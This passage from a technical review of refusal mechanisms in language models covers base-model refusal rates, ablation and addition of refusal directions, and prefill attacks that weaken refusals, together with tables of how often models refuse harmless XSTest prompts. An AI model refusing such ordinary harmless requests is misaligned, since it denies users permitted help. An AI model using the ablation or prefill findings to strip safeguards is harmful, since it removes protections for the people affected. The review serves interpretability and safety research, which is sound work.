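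Transcripts and instruction data are a more serious concern. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) examined Olmo 3 7B, whose training data is public. Before post-training, the model goes through mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected material that includes reasoning written by other AI models. The researchers also collected 1,800 documents from the pretraining and mid-training data with a paragraph that begins "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". Some of these may be ordinary human writing, but "As an AI" is hard to attribute to anyone except a chatbot or someone imitating one.

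LLaMA 1 is the best evidence against the objection that base models refuse because their pretraining data contains chatbot refusals. All the web text in its data dates from before November 2022, and the other sources make up less than a tenth of the total and are unlikely to contain such refusals. Kissane and colleagues also acknowledge that Qi and colleagues (2024) had already found refusals in the base version of Llama 2 7B, whose data ends in September 2022.

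After readers raised the objection, one of Kissane's team tested Pythia 12B, an older model trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. When its prompts had plain user and assistant labels, it refused 13% of harmful requests, though it often produced nonsense. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that the phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in 383 billion tokens of the Pile, so Pythia can't have learned to refuse by copying that phrase. In Dolma, a newer pretraining collection, the phrase occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens, compared with 2,664 and 4,907 times per billion in two sets of post-training data.

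Refusal rates in other base models also show no clear break at ChatGPT's release. The table adds results from *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), which tested three recent base models on 200 direct harmful requests.

| Base model | Study | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | Kissane and colleagues, follow-up | 13% |
| LLaMA 1 7B | Kissane and colleagues | about half |
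| Mistral 7B | Yu and colleagues | 15.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yu and colleagues | 35.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Yu and colleagues | 48.0% |
| Ministral | *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* | 29.5% |
| Recent LLaMA | *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* | 47.5% |
| Recent Qwen | *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* | 97.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Wang, Dravid and colleagues | 56.3% |

The studies use different requests, prompts and scoring methods, so small differences in refusal rates mean little. But LLaMA 1 refused about as often as Llama 3 8B did in a later test, and Mistral 7B refused about as rarely as Pythia. The recent Qwen model refused 97.5% of the time, nearly as often as a finished chat model, plausibly because its pretraining data included safety material.

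These replies show that a base model can refuse without having seen ChatGPT's answers, but they don't show that ordinary web text produces the mechanism that chat models use. The evidence for a shared mechanism comes from Gemma and Qwen, which may have seen chatbot refusals, while the ablation failed in LLaMA 1, which had not seen them. Three models are too few to attribute this difference to contamination, since LLaMA 1 is also older and less capable. Ablating a refusal direction in Pythia would be a useful test, although its refusal rate is only 13%, so the ablation could produce only a small drop.

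### How much of the refusal comes from the prompt

A base model predicts how a document continues. When the document is a conversation in which a user asks an assistant for help with a crime, a refusal is a reasonable prediction, because assistants tend to turn down such requests. If the same request went to a character labelled "henchman", the likely continuation would be different. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes post-training as teaching a base model to play a particular character, the AI assistant. A prompt can suggest a similar character without changing any weights.

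Pythia's refusal rate rose from 13% to 100% when the prompt began with Vicuna's introduction, which describes a conversation between a curious user and an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. The introduction contains no instruction to refuse anything. But many of Pythia's answers were incompetent refusals, and the follow-up gives no refusal rate for harmless requests, so it's unclear whether the introduction made Pythia safer or just unhelpful.

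Kissane and colleagues removed this introduction when they tested LLaMA 1, so that it wouldn't prompt refusals. Their other prompts still suggested an assistant. The Qwen base model could handle its chat version's format, but Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense, so the researchers added colons and changed the label of the answering speaker from "model" to "assistant". This was a sensible way to get readable answers, but it also named the character whose refusals they wanted to measure. They warn against giving much weight to the exact refusal rates, because small edits to the prompt can change them considerably.

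Wang, Dravid and colleagues tested the Olmo 3 base model on XSTest, whose safe prompts resemble dangerous ones. They used plain user and assistant labels and generated eight answers per prompt. Without further intervention, the model refused 56.3% of the unsafe prompts and 5.5% of the safe ones. Because the safe and unsafe prompts have similar wording, this is better evidence of selective refusal than a comparison with everyday instructions.

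They then supplied the opening of each answer and let the model continue. After "I'm sorry", it refused unsafe prompts in all but seven of about 1,600 answers, and it also refused safe prompts. After a space and the word "Okay", it refused 38.2% of the unsafe prompts. When the opening was a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", it refused 81.9% of the unsafe prompts and only 4.2% of the safe ones. In Olmo's training data, that opening often leads into long reasoning, and the model began to discuss the request before answering. In two Qwen 3 base models, the same opening reduced refusals.

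If $c$ is the opening of an answer to prompt $x$, the refusal rate is

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(\text{refuse} \mid x, c)$$

This separates how often the model starts with a given opening from what it does afterwards. Suppose a base model opens with an apology 40% of the time and then always refuses, but refuses after only 10% of other openings. Its refusal rate is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 46%. If safety training raises the share of apologies to 90% and changes nothing else, the rate becomes 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 91%. These numbers are invented, but they resemble the averages that Kissane and colleagues found for base and chat models. A large change in behaviour can therefore come from changing only how often the model opens with an apology.

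Whether that happens in real safety training is a separate question. For mathematical reasoning, Wang, Dravid and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed Olmo mainly at the first two tokens. They also showed that training data creates the link between an opening and what follows. When they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the mid-training data and retrained the model, accuracy on solutions that began with "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%.

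They did not run this experiment for refusal, and found only that opening with "I'm sorry" moved the model's activations closer to those from refusal-like documents in the training data. Removing these documents and retraining would directly test whether they cause a base model's refusals.

### The limits of keyword scoring

Kissane and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a common phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry". This method works fairly well for chat models, which use a few standard openings. Base models write more freely, so the researchers expected to miss some of their refusals. For example, a blunt "No" would not count.

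Keyword scoring can also overcount refusals. "I'm sorry, I don't understand" and "I'm sorry, that would be illegal" begin with the same phrase, so the score can't separate incompetent refusals from refusals on grounds of harm. This is a particular problem for LLaMA 1 and Pythia, the two models used to answer the contamination objection. Reading the answers revealed the incompetent refusals, but the published percentages combine both kinds.

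Arditi and colleagues looked for refusal phrases anywhere in the answer, which creates other errors. A base model might write a story in which a character says "I can't", and the story would count as a refusal. Their appendix on scoring also gives an example of an answer that opens with a refusal and then provides the harmful material anyway. They therefore used a separate classifier to judge whether an answer was harmful.

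A base model may also neither refuse nor give a harmful answer, for example by repeating the question, changing the subject or writing something useless. In the Olmo 3 test, a classifier judged refusal and harm separately. Without a fixed opening, the model refused 56.3% of the unsafe prompts and gave harmful answers to 27.3%, which leaves about 16% in neither group. Counting every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful would give a rate of 43.7%, about 1.6 times the measured rate.

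### Safety training inside pretraining

Some developers now put safety material into pretraining data on purpose. To build the dataset RefuseWeb, Maini and colleagues had a language model turn very harmful web pages into conversations in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and explains why. They often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as "student" and "teacher", so that the refusals would not all come from one character. They also rewrote less harmful pages with added context and turned the refusal conversations into articles about ethics.

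After pretraining on all this material, and before any instruction training, the model produced harmful continuations for 11% of unsafe prompts, compared with 44% for a model with standard pretraining. The test used unfinished text instead of requests to an assistant, so it measures whether a model continues harmful text rather than how often it explicitly refuses.

In Safety Reflection Pretraining, Li and colleagues add safety labels to the training text instead of conversations. They divide each document into passages of up to about a hundred words, and a small classifier labels each one safe or unsafe. They insert each label directly after its passage. An unsafe label also names the type of harm and ends the document, so the model learns to stop at that point. The researchers trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of this text and kept using the labels in post-training.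 Direct harmful requests almost never succeeded against this model or against a comparison model trained without labels. Attacks such as supplying the start of a compliant answer succeeded much less often against the model trained with labels.

To test whether the timing matters, a second model was trained with such labels only during post-training. After all training, it recognised 80.4% of unsafe answers, while the model that had also seen the labels in pretraining recognised 91.2%. However, slightly fewer of the answers that the model with pretraining labels called unsafe really were unsafe (94.9%, compared with 97.8%). Labels in pretraining probably improve recognition because pretraining supplies a much wider range of examples than a post-training dataset does.

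The term "base model" refers to a stage of training and no longer implies that a model has had no safety training. Even the comparison model in Li and colleagues' experiment learned from FineWeb-Edu, web text that its developers had filtered for quality and safety. If a refusal direction appears in both the base and chat versions of a model like those of Maini and colleagues, the developers may have put it there during pretraining. Transfer of the direction between the two versions would still show that post-training reuses an earlier mechanism. Researchers need models with known training data, such as OLMo 2, to find out whether ordinary text is enough to create that mechanism. Preferably, they would compare versions of one model that differ only in whether the pretraining data contains refusals.

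## Llama 3.1 before and after post-training: transfer in one direction only

The base versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 stop refusing when researchers ablate the refusal direction of the matching chat model, an example of backward transfer. In April 2025, Du and colleagues tested forward transfer by applying refusal directions from base models to the post-trained versions. The base model's direction had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, although a direction from a different assistant built on the same base model worked well.

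### Three Llama models and three directions

The study compares the Llama 3.1 8B base model with two assistants. One is a supervised fine-tuned model from Tulu 3, the Allen Institute for AI's open post-training recipe. The other is Instruct, Meta's own chat model, whose training also included direct preference optimization. Each developer started from the base model's weights, so Instruct isn't a later stage of the Tulu model.

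For each model, Du and colleagues computed candidate directions from 128 harmful requests and 128 everyday instructions, then kept the one with the largest effect on refusal. They ablated directions on 100 harmful requests, added them on 100 harmless ones, and identified refusals by their opening phrases. The table shows the share of requests refused, and a dash means they report no test.

| Model and test | No intervention | Base direction | Tulu direction | Instruct direction |
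|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: harmful requests, ablation | 21% | 17% | – | – |
| Base: harmless requests, addition | 1% | 59% | – | – |
| Tulu: harmful requests, ablation | 99% | 99% | 79% | – |
| Tulu: harmless requests, addition | 1% | 85% | 100% | – |
| Instruct: harmful requests, ablation | 98% | 95% | 36% | 1% |
| Instruct: harmless requests, addition | 0% | 8% | 98% | 100% |

The base direction also has a very low cosine similarity with the other two. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that forward transfer is limited.

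The ablation results are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because ablating the base direction has little effect even in the base model. It lowered refusals there from 21 to 17 out of 100, a difference that could easily be chance. In the Tulu model, ablating the model's own direction still leaves 79% of harmful requests refused, so the 99% refused after ablating the base direction is little evidence about transfer.

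Addition gives better evidence. Adding the base model's refusal direction made the base model refuse 59% of harmless requests but had little effect in Instruct. This is notable because adding a refusal direction usually causes refusals easily, as Joad and colleagues found with 11 different directions in Gemma. However, Du and colleagues added each vector at its original length, and the base model's vector may be too short to make Instruct refuse.

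The Tulu model is the exception, since adding the base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, more than the base model did with the same direction added. Du and colleagues suggest that the Tulu model is more inclined to refuse, and that preference optimization made Instruct less so. The comparison can't isolate the effect of preference optimization, because the two models also differ in their supervised training and data. Some of the 85% may also reflect an inability to answer, because the list of refusal phrases includes "I don't", which matches replies such as "I don't understand".

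### Truthfulness transfers with little loss

Post-training is unlikely to have rearranged the residual stream as a whole, since no direction from the base model would then work afterwards. Du and colleagues computed a truthfulness direction as the difference in means between true and false statements, for example about which country a city is in. This direction was very similar in the base model and both assistants.

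They first used the direction to classify statements, training on five datasets and testing on the sixth. In Instruct, the base model's direction classified 95.9% of the statements about cities correctly, compared with 94.7% for Instruct's own direction. Across all six datasets, the base direction's accuracy ranged from 2.3 percentage points below that of Instruct's own direction to 3.8 points above it.

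They then added the direction to make the models call false statements true, and subtracted it to do the opposite. If $P$ is the average probability of the answer "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the effect on false statements is

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}}{1 - P_{\text{before}}}$$

A value of 1 means the model switches completely to "TRUE". For the statements about cities, where the published figure covers both kinds of switch, the base model's direction had an effect of 0.90 in Instruct, and Instruct's own direction had an effect of 0.88. The effects of the two directions differed by at most 0.04 on every dataset. The results were similar in Mistral 7B.

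These interventions acted on layers 8 to 12 of Llama, and the refusal directions all came from layer 11. Directions from the base model can therefore still work in these layers after post-training, so the poor transfer of refusal needs a more specific explanation.

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) also finds that truthfulness carries over. It transfers probes, which are classifiers trained on activations, from one model to another through a fitted map. When the data for fitting the map included prompts from the task, the average recovery for a TruthfulQA probe was 99% from a base model to its instruction-tuned version and 101% in reverse. For sentiment, the figures were 101% and 97%. A probe for ARC, a set of science exam questions, transferred less well, at 80% and 92%. The study leaves out refusal because base models don't refuse reliably.

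That reason also weakens the contrast between truthfulness and refusal in Llama. The base model can judge simple statements, so its activations provide many clear examples of the difference between true and false ones. It refuses only about a fifth of harmful requests, so a refusal direction is much harder to estimate. Some of the difference between the two results may therefore come from the quality of the estimates rather than from what post-training changed.

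### Two assistants built on the same base

Ablating the Tulu direction lowered Instruct's refusals by 62 percentage points, compared with 97 for Instruct's own direction. Adding the Tulu direction worked almost as well as adding Instruct's own. Neither model was trained from the other, so this compatibility must come from their shared base model, similar training data, or both.

The Tulu direction had a much larger effect in Instruct than in the Tulu model, where ablating it lowered refusals by only 20 points. One possible reason is that refusal in the Tulu model depends on several directions, while refusal in Instruct depends more heavily on this one. Du and colleagues don't report testing Instruct's direction in the Tulu model.

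The connection and construction accounts can both explain the compatibility. If the base model already distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, as the connection account holds, two developers who train it to refuse may each attach refusal to that distinction. For the construction account, Labunets proposes that training pushes activations toward the output vector of the word that opens a refusal. Tulu and Instruct started from the same base model weights, including the output vectors. If both sets of training data contain many refusals that begin with the same words, training will push both models in similar directions, even without a shared concept of harm.

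The Tulu direction works in Instruct, but the base direction doesn't. On either explanation, then, the base model contributes something that its own difference in means doesn't capture well. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by post-training one base model twice, with refusals that open in different words. If the direction from each model still worked in the other, a shared concept of harm would be the better explanation.

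In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compare separately trained assistants under more controlled conditions. They trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning about whether a request is safe, and ORPO, a form of preference tuning. Both kinds of supervised fine-tuning used 16,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO learns from a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts built from BeaverTails. Differences between ORPO and the other methods may therefore come partly from the data.

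In all three model families, each training method gave a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. The directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. In Gemma, the cosine between the fine-tuning and ORPO directions fell from 0.8 to 0.72 through the late layers. By the formula $1 - c^2$, where $c$ is the cosine, ablating one would leave 36 to 48% of the gap along the other. Random variation in the prompts probably doesn't explain the difference between these two directions, because directions from resampled prompts had cosines above 0.9 in Gemma.

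The distance from the reasoning-trained models is harder to interpret. In Gemma and Qwen3, these models write out their reasoning before they answer, so at the end of a prompt they are about to start reasoning, not to refuse. A direction measured there may differ just because the decision whether to refuse comes later. Nguyen and colleagues also compared only the angles between the models' directions and didn't apply one model's direction in another. Du and colleagues' test of the Tulu direction in Instruct is therefore more direct evidence of compatibility.

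### Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5: one failure and one partial success

In an appendix, Du and colleagues repeat the forward test on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the two models in which backward transfer had worked. The table gives refusal rates in the chat versions.

| Chat model and test | No intervention | Base direction | Own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B: harmful requests, ablation | 98% | 87% | 0% |
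| Gemma 2 9B: harmless requests, addition | 2% | 9% | 75% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B: harmful requests, ablation | 85% | 13% | 4% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B: harmless requests, addition | 3% | 27% | 68% |

Du and colleagues conclude that neither base direction transfers successfully. This is fair for Gemma but not for Qwen, where ablating the base direction lowered refusals by 72 percentage points. Ablating the chat model's own direction lowered them by 81 points, so the base direction had 89% of that effect, though it worked much less well when added.

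Together with the backward transfer in *Base LLMs refuse too*, this means that under ablation the direction transfers both ways in Qwen 1.5, as the strengthening account predicts, but only from the chat model to the base model in Gemma 2. For Llama 3.1, "one-way transfer" is partly an inference from these other models, because Du and colleagues didn't apply the Instruct direction in the base model. Even if they had, ablation could have lowered the base model's refusal rate by at most 21 points.

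### How transfer can be one-way

Transfer could work only one way, even though cosine similarity is symmetric, if one model's refusal is stronger than the other's. Suppose each model refuses when a request's projection on its own refusal direction exceeds 3, and harmless requests average 0. Harmful requests average 4 in the base model and 10 in the chat model, and the cosine between the two models' directions is 0.8. Ablating either model's direction in the other leaves 36% (1 − 0.8²) of the gap between harmful and harmless requests. The average for harmful requests falls to 1.44 in the base model, which stops refusing, and to 3.6 in the chat model, which still refuses.

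These numbers are invented, but they show that one-way transfer is possible even if safety training has mostly strengthened an existing mechanism. The chat model may instead keep the base model's mechanism and add a new one that still works when the old one is ablated. Counting refusals can't distinguish these cases well, but measuring the probability of a refusal opening might, because in the first case ablation should lower it noticeably even when the model still refuses.

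Neither explanation fits Llama 3.1 easily, because the cosine between its base and Instruct directions is so low. Arditi and colleagues found that the chat model's direction separates harmful from harmless requests in the Llama 3 base model. Their finding is compatible with the low cosine because it concerns only separation, which is possible even when the cosine is low.

The choice of token position may have lowered the cosine in Llama. The selected directions come from the fourth-to-last token in the base model, the second-to-last in Tulu and the last in Instruct. The base model's prompt ended with a line break, the word "Assistant" and a colon. If each of these is one token, the fourth-to-last token is the end of the user's request. The base direction would then reflect what the model has just read, while the Instruct direction would reflect what it is about to write. Token position can't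 explain failed transfer in general, though, because in Gemma both versions used the last token at layer 23 and the base direction still failed.

A base direction may also capture harmful content more than refusal. At a refusal rate of 21%, the Llama base model would refuse only about 27 of the 128 harmful requests used to compute its direction. Unless a filter removed the rest, the harmful average comes mostly from requests the model would answer. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that steering harmless requests along a harmfulness direction doesn't always cause refusal, which would fit the weak effect in Instruct. But adding the base direction made the base model refuse 59% of harmless requests, so the direction can't capture only harmful content and probably mixes it with refusal.

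An earlier paper, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023), avoided this problem by keeping the request the same. The researchers used multiple-choice questions with one answer that refuses and one that complies. They appended each answer's letter to the same question and took the difference between the activations at the two letters, so any harm in the question itself largely cancelled out. They computed vectors this way for refusal and six other behaviours. Vectors from the Llama 2 7B base model had a significant effect in the chat model, especially at layers 10 to 15.

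This suggests that a base model can represent refusing as a response in a form that its chat version still uses, even if comparing harmful and harmless requests doesn't reveal it. However, the transfer test measured which answer letter the model preferred, and the result may not carry over to written refusals. When Panickssery and colleagues steered the chat model's written answers with its own refusal vector, GPT-4 rated refusal at 4.62 out of 10 with the vector added and 4.60 with it subtracted. A more direct test would be to extract a direction from paired answers in the Llama 3.1 base model and ablate it while Instruct responds to harmful requests.

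## OLMo 2 and controlled training runs: when the direction starts to govern refusal

Comparing the Llama 3.1 base model with a finished assistant can show that the refusal direction changed, but not at which stage of training. For OLMo 2, an open model, the Allen Institute for AI has released checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from each stage. In August 2026, Labunets tested five checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter version. Ablating the refusal direction had almost no effect in the base model, some effect after supervised fine-tuning, and a substantially larger effect after preference tuning. Yet the direction itself barely moved after supervised fine-tuning.

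The released checkpoints differ in too many ways to show what caused this. Other experiments change one part of training at a time, such as the wording of the refusals, the training objective or the last stretch of pretraining.

### Five checkpoints of one model

The five checkpoints are the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after direct preference optimization, the model after a first round of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and the finished Instruct model. For each one, Labunets ran 60 harmful prompts from AdvBench, computed a difference in means at every layer, and counted refusals before and after ablation.

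The base model refused few of the prompts, and ablating the refusal direction changed little. The other four checkpoints refused nearly all of them. Their refusal directions are closely aligned with the final model's throughout the network, and the vectors have similar lengths. The growing effect of ablation therefore can't come mainly from a change in where the direction points.

Ablation can only remove refusals that would otherwise occur, so the result for the base model is weak evidence about whether it has a refusal mechanism. Labunets acknowledges that the base model may have a mechanism this method doesn't detect. Adding the base direction would be a more informative test, and the same test produced refusals in the Llama 3.1 base model.

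After supervised fine-tuning, many refusals survive ablation of the refusal direction, so they probably depend on something else. Du and colleagues found the same in the Tulu model, which had also received only supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning may weaken the other mechanisms behind refusal, or make later layers rely more on the refusal direction. We can't tell which by comparing the checkpoints, because the training stages also differ in their data and number of steps.

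Labunets computed and tested each direction on the same prompts, which probably makes ablation look more effective than it would on new prompts. The comparison also covers only one small model and only English.

### Why refusals that begin alike could share a direction

Labunets attributes the dominant refusal direction to the repeated opening words of refusals in the training data. The argument starts from the gradient given with the construction account, for a target answer that begins with the token $t$:

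$$g = Wp - w_t$$

Here $W$ holds the output vectors of all tokens, $w_t$ is the vector for token $t$, and $p$ is the model's current prediction. If every refusal begins with "I", a prompt about fraud and a prompt about weapons have the same $w_t$, so training pushes their activations in similar directions unless the predictions differ greatly.

For $N$ prompts, the gradients form the rows of a matrix:

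$$G = (P - E)\,W^\top$$

Row $i$ of $P$ contains the model's predictions for prompt $i$. Row $i$ of $E$ has a 1 in the column for the first token of the target answer and 0 everywhere else.

Stable rank measures how far the rows of a matrix concentrate along one direction. It is defined as

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M \rVert_F^2}{\lVert M \rVert_2^2} = \frac{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

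where $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the singular values of $M$, from largest to smallest. The numerator is the total squared length of all the rows. The denominator is the largest part of that total that lies along any single direction. If all the rows lie on one line, the stable rank is 1. If even the best single direction captures only a quarter of the total, it is 4.

For the matrix of first tokens, a lemma gives the stable rank directly. If token $k$ opens $c_k$ of the $N$ answers, and so has the share $f_k = c_k/N$, then

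$$\mathrm{sr}(E) = \frac{N}{\max_k c_k} = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

Each row of $E$ has length 1, so the total squared length is $N$. Rows for different tokens are perpendicular, so no single direction can capture more of this total than the rows of the most common token contribute.

If 80 refusals all open with "I", the stable rank is 80/80 = 1. If four openings occur 20 times each, it is 80/20 = 4. If three openings have shares of 60%, 20% and 20%, the most common one occurs 48 times, and the stable rank is 80/48, or about 1.67. Replacing the two rarer openings with many different ones would not change this value, because it depends only on the share of the most common opening.

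The lemma describes only the targets, and two things can weaken the link to the refusal direction. The output vectors of different openings may be similar, which would lower the stable rank of $G$. Training also changes the model's weights, and the activations move only as a result. For a small step of size $\eta$, the activation $h$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta h \approx -\eta\, J J^\top g$$

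where $J$ describes how the activation responds to each weight. The actual change can therefore point in a different direction from the push.

To measure the actual change, Labunets trained the Instruct model for one very small step on a single prompt, recorded how the activations moved, and restored the weights before the next prompt. The average change pointed toward the refusal direction when the target was a refusal, and the opposite way when the target was a random English word or the answer the model gave after ablation. This pattern was clearest in the middle of the network. Each set had 60 prompts, but the changes had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3, as did the differences between harmful activations and the harmless average.

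The main axis of the changes partly matched the refusal direction. In the middle layer used for the test, their average cosine was 0.56, so about 31% of the axis's squared length lay along the refusal direction.

It is also hard to tell from the finished model where the direction came from. If a model already refuses by means of a certain direction, almost any training step that makes refusal more likely should move its activations along that direction, whatever created it. All three accounts of safety training would predict this. Repeating the measurement in the base model would be a better test of the proposed origin.

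### Varying the opening words

If repeated openings concentrate refusal in one direction, more varied openings should spread it across several. Labunets first tested this without training the model. He paired 80 harmful prompts, which the Instruct model had refused with an answer beginning with "I", with target refusals from a pool of 1 to 16 phrases, each with a different first token. The stable rank of the gradients rose as the pool grew. It was also about twice as high in a middle layer as in the last one, so the variety in the targets wasn't lost as the gradients passed back through the network.

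Another test used nine sets of 80 prompts from WildJailbreak, a safety dataset. The refusals in each set used between 1 and 16 different openings. The model's activations had a higher stable rank on sets with more openings, and ablation had somewhat less effect on those sets. However, the sets contain different prompts, so sets with more openings may also cover more varied topics. The model's own refusals also remained much less varied than those in the dataset.

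A fine-tuning experiment avoids this problem by keeping the prompts the same. Labunets trained separate copies of the Instruct model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions that it had previously answered. Each copy's training refusals used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, in equal shares. He compared the copies, each at its first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions. With more openings, the stable rank was higher, and ablation removed fewer refusals.

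He also followed two of the copies through training. In both, the effect of ablation peaked early and then declined. At the peak, ablation lowered the refusal rate by 55 percentage points in the copy trained with 8 openings and by 37.5 points in the copy trained with 16. If these rates refer to the 40 chemistry questions, the difference between the copies is only seven refusals. In the released checkpoints, by contrast, ablation had a larger effect at later stages, so a direction's control over refusal doesn't always grow with more training.

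*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for training a model to have several refusal directions at once, and checks whether directions found at different points in training still work in the final model. In Llama 3 8B, adding any one of five directions lowered compliance with harmless requests below 80%, and three of the five lowered it below 10%. Six directions in Gemma 2 2B and four in Gemma 2 9B also lowered it below 80%. But inducing refusal by adding each direction is weak evidence that the directions work through separate mechanisms, as it was for the 11 directions that Joad and colleagues tested.

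### Does this favour the construction account?

The chemistry experiment partly supports the construction account. The questions were harmless and the model had answered them before, so it learned to refuse them from the new training data. The questions were the same in every copy, so only the wording of the refusals affected how much refusal depended on one direction.

But every copy started from the Instruct model, which already refused harmful requests. Fine-tuning may have linked the existing refusal mechanism to chemistry instead of building a new one. To find out, researchers could ablate the refusal direction computed before fine-tuning and see whether the chemistry refusals disappeared.

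The first-token explanation is also incomplete, because it explains why the pushes from many harmful prompts might align but not how the model learns which prompts to refuse. An assistant's training data also contains harmless prompts whose answers begin in other ways, so the model needs some signal to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. A representation of harm from pretraining is an obvious candidate. Safety training could then build the refusal response while pretraining supplies the representation that triggers it, which is close to the connection account.

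Labunets notes that the derivation covers only supervised fine-tuning. But in the released checkpoints, ablation became much more effective after direct preference optimization, which uses a different loss. The derivation may therefore explain where the direction came from but not why refusal later came to depend on it.

Yu and colleagues provide evidence that safety training can build on an earlier mechanism. They trained the Llama 3 8B base model on refusals and searched for a refusal circuit at successive early checkpoints, starting each search from the circuit found at the previous one. The overlap between circuits at neighbouring checkpoints, measured as before, fell from 0.98 at the start to 0.78 after 20 checkpoints. Overlap with the base model's circuit was about 0.60 after several training steps.

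Two circuits of the same size with an overlap of $J$ share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their neurons. An overlap of 0.60 means they share about 75%, compared with about 41% for the separate searches described earlier. The strengthening account predicts this kind of gradual change. However, a search that starts from an old circuit tends to stay close to it, so finding a circuit that resembles the base model's doesn't show that the trained model relies on it.

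### Three training objectives

In September 2026, Nguyen and colleagues found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with reasoning and ORPO each moved the refusal direction somewhere different in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3. If safety training mainly strengthened a direction already in the base model, the three methods should have ended up with similar directions.

The methods also produced very different behaviour. The table gives the share of StrongREJECT prompts (harmful requests, often disguised) that received a harmful answer, and the share of XSTest prompts (harmless but alarming-sounding) that the model refused.

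| Model | Training | Harmful answers | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None (base model) | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | Supervised | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | Supervised with reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None (base model) | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | Supervised | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | Supervised with reasoning | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | None (base model) | 33.3% | 17.2% |
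| | Supervised | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | Supervised with reasoning | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 3.8% | 32.0% |

After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, Llama refused nearly 60% of the harmless prompts, so alarming words alone were often enough to trigger a refusal. The Gemma version trained with reasoning refused fewer than 1%. Refusal directions from such different models may differ partly because different features of a request trigger refusal, not only because the models carry out refusal differently.

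The distance between the directions varies by layer. In Gemma, all three partly converge in layers 13 to 21 of 42 before separating again. In Qwen3, only the supervised and ORPO directions converge in the middle layers, and Llama shows the least convergence. The Gemma result may mean that the three versions share a representation of harm in the middle layers and use it differently later. Nguyen and colleagues suggest instead that Gemma's directions may stay closer because Gemma learned partly from a larger model's outputs, though they didn't test this.

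They also measured the length of the refusal vector relative to the average activation at each layer. After supervised fine-tuning or ORPO, this relative length in Llama and Qwen3 peaked between about layers 22 and 30, then fell in later layers. After training with reasoning, it rose gradually across layers with no sharp peak.

The first-token explanation suggests a reason for this in Qwen3. The model trained with reasoning begins its answers to both harmful and harmless requests with the same marker, which opens the reasoning. Since the first token is the same, the loss on it does little to train the model to separate the two kinds of request at the end of the prompt. This can't fully explain the result in Llama, because the Llama model often refused direct harmful requests without writing any reasoning first, and its direction still differed from the other two.

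These results count against a simple form of the strengthening account, in which every method amplifies the same direction. They don't rule out a shared mechanism, because the comparison measures only the angles between directions. Nguyen and colleagues trained each version with only one random seed. Repeating each method's training with a different seed would show how far two directions can differ by chance.

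### Refusal in a model that reasons first

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, its decision to refuse may depend on that text as well as on the activations at the end of the prompt. Yang, Meier and colleagues (May 2026) tested this in *Beyond a Single Direction*, using a version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek had trained on a larger model's written reasoning. They found that activations and written reasoning jointly maintain refusal. When they kept the model's original reasoning in place, intervening on the refusal direction changed far fewer answers than it usually does in ordinary chat models.

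The written reasoning can thus preserve a refusal when the signal in the activations weakens. It also partly determines the decision on its own, since reasoning produced under one condition still affected the answer under another. But Yang and colleagues tested only one model on 100 prompts, and they didn't establish which statements in the reasoning affect the answer.

This is another reason to be cautious about the distance between reasoning-trained models and the others when directions are computed from activations at the end of the prompt. A fair comparison would also measure activations just before the final answer.

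### Six models with different final pretraining data

The experiments so far vary what happens after pretraining. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, July 2026) instead varied the last text a model is trained on before post-training. It reported that this text can affect how much refusal the model later loses, even when refusal rates after supervised fine-tuning don't reveal a difference.

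They started from an early checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B that had read about 49 billion tokens, and made six copies. Each copy then read another 500 million tokens, about 1% of what it had already seen, from one source:

- ordinary web text
- web text selected with a different quality filter
- discussions of how AI systems should behave
- safety text, with harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them
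- mathematical web pages
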